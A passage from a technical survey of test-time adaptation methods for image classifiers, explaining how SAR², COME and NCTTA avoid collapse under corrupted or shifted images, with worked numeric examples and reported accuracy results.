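This inequity measure is closely related to the prediction concentration that triggers resets in Lim and colleagues' ASR. In a network whose last layer is linear, the scores for the average features equal the average of the images' scores. On a single batch, inequity is therefore prediction concentration plus log C. SAR² tries to keep this quantity from rising, instead of resetting after it does.

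On the ResNet-50 under Gaussian noise at severity 3, where Tent works, inequity and redundancy both stayed within a stable range. At severity 5, both were higher even before adaptation. Inequity then grew faster and faster early on, while redundancy stayed level at first and jumped when the model collapsed. This supports the view that a bias towards some classes comes before collapse, although the measurements alone do not prove that the bias causes it.

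Computing the penalties directly on a batch would cause problems if all the images showed dogs, because their features should then be similar and their average should look like a dog. SAR² therefore keeps an average of the features for each class in memory, and each new image updates the average of the class the model predicts for it. The penalties use one average per class, so a class that fills the whole batch counts no more than one last seen a hundred batches ago.

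In the one-feature example, the inequity penalty moves the boundary towards its best position at x = 3, which entropy minimization fails to do. After the shift of 3, the images classified as A average about −0.5, and those classified as B average about 3.3. The classifier assigns the midpoint of these averages, 1.4, to B with more than 99% confidence, so the penalty moves the boundary up towards 1.4. The averages then change, which moves the midpoint further up, and the boundary approaches x = 3.

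The penalty also does little harm when the classes really are unequal. If 92% of the images belong to B and there is no shift, the midpoint is at about 0.2, so the penalty barely moves the boundary. In the same case, DSBR's equal weights pushed the boundary into class B. SAR² also minimizes entropy, which can counteract the penalty, so the result depends on the penalty's weight in the loss.

*Adapt in the Wild* reports 21.9% higher accuracy than SAR, and much less variation between runs, for the group-normalized ResNet-50 in a continuous test with uneven class frequencies. SAR² did not need its reset in any of the experiments. The continuous test includes one kind of semantic shift, a change over time in which classes occur, but it does not include misleading backgrounds. If a network has learned to associate forest backgrounds with the label "landbird", the stored average for "landbird"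 includes the waterbirds it mislabels, and both penalties can be low while those birds remain misclassified.

### COME: less weight for predictions with little evidence

COME, which Zhang, Bian and colleagues introduced in 2024, changes what counts as a confident prediction. It replaces the entropy loss with one based on a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over lists of class probabilities. Nielen and colleagues describe this loss as reducing the influence of predictions with little evidence behind them.

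A small example shows how a Dirichlet distribution separates the amount of evidence from its balance. Suppose a classifier assigns each class k an amount of evidence eₖ that is never negative. With a neutral starting assumption, the expected probability of class k is

(eₖ + 1) / (Σⱼ eⱼ + C)

If one image yields evidence of 18, 1 and 1 for cat, dog and fox, the probability of "cat" is 0.83. If a second image yields 1.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the proportions are the same but the probability is only 0.56. A loss of this type can account for the greater uncertainty about the second image.

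COME changes the objective instead of removing images at a fixed threshold. It can help when severe noise leaves little evidence for any class. But the model estimates that evidence itself, so it may assign high evidence to the wrong bird when a photograph has a clear forest background.

### Moving features towards several plausible classes

Chen, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Collapse in Test-Time Adaptation*, start from neural collapse, a pattern found in ordinary training. Late in training, when a network already classifies all its training images correctly, the features of each class move closer to their average. Each class average also aligns with that class's weight vector, which the last layer uses to compute the class's score. Neural collapse is unrelated to the kind of collapse in which a model assigns everything to one class.

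Chen and colleagues show that this alignment also holds for single training images. They measure it as the distance between an image's feature vector h and a class's weight vector w, after scaling both to length one:

d = ‖ h/‖h‖ − w/‖w‖ ‖

The distance between correctly classified training images and their true class's weights shrinks towards zero during training. Misclassified ImageNet-C images with severe noise or snow lie far from their true class's weights and closer to those of the class the model predicts. This difference grows as the corruption becomes more severe. Chen and colleagues conclude that this misalignment is the main cause of the loss in accuracy.

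It is doubtful whether this is a cause. Without a bias term, the score for a class is ‖w‖ · ‖h‖ · cos(h, w), and the squared distance d² between the normalized vectors is 2 − 2cos(h, w). If all weight vectors have the same length, the class with the highest score is always the nearest one, so saying that a misclassified image lies nearer to the wrong class only restates that the model misclassified it.

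They also found that misclassified images lie further from their predicted class than correctly classified images do. So even under severe corruption, wrong predictions tend to be weaker matches, which fits the earlier finding that confidence still carries some information on corrupted photographs.

Their method, NCTTA, combines distance and probability to choose target classes for each image.

1. It converts the distances to all classes into scores between 0 and 1 that add up to one, with higher scores for nearer classes.
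2. It takes a weighted average of these scores and the model's ordinary probabilities.
3. The k classes with the highest averages become the targets.
4. The loss pulls the image's features towards the targets' weight vectors and pushes them away from those of the other classes.

NCTTA also minimizes entropy and leaves out high-entropy images, so it both changes the objective and selects samples.

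Distance and probability can disagree when the weight vectors differ in length. Suppose the weight vector for "cat" has length 1 and the one for "dog" has length 1.5. A feature vector of length 5 has a cosine of 0.6 with "cat" and 0.5 with "dog". The scores are 3.0 for "cat" and 3.75 for "dog", so the model predicts "dog" with 68% confidence, although the feature vector is closer in direction to "cat". With equal weight on distance and probability, "cat" averages about 0.60 and becomes the first target.

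If the weight vectors have equal length, the two rankings agree and distance cannot correct the prediction. NCTTA can still benefit from using several targets. For example, if the model ranks Norwich terrier first and the correct class, Norfolk terrier, second, two targets include the correct class, whereas entropy minimization strengthens only Norwich terrier.

Chen and colleagues report an average accuracy of 66.6% on ImageNet-C, 14.5 points above Tent, and 78.3% on severely corrupted CIFAR-10-C images. These results are for corrupted images, where the right class is often still among the model's top few predictions. When a two-class model classifies a duck in a forest, a single target may be wrong, and two targets would include both classes. If an object belongs to none of the model's classes, every target is wrong.
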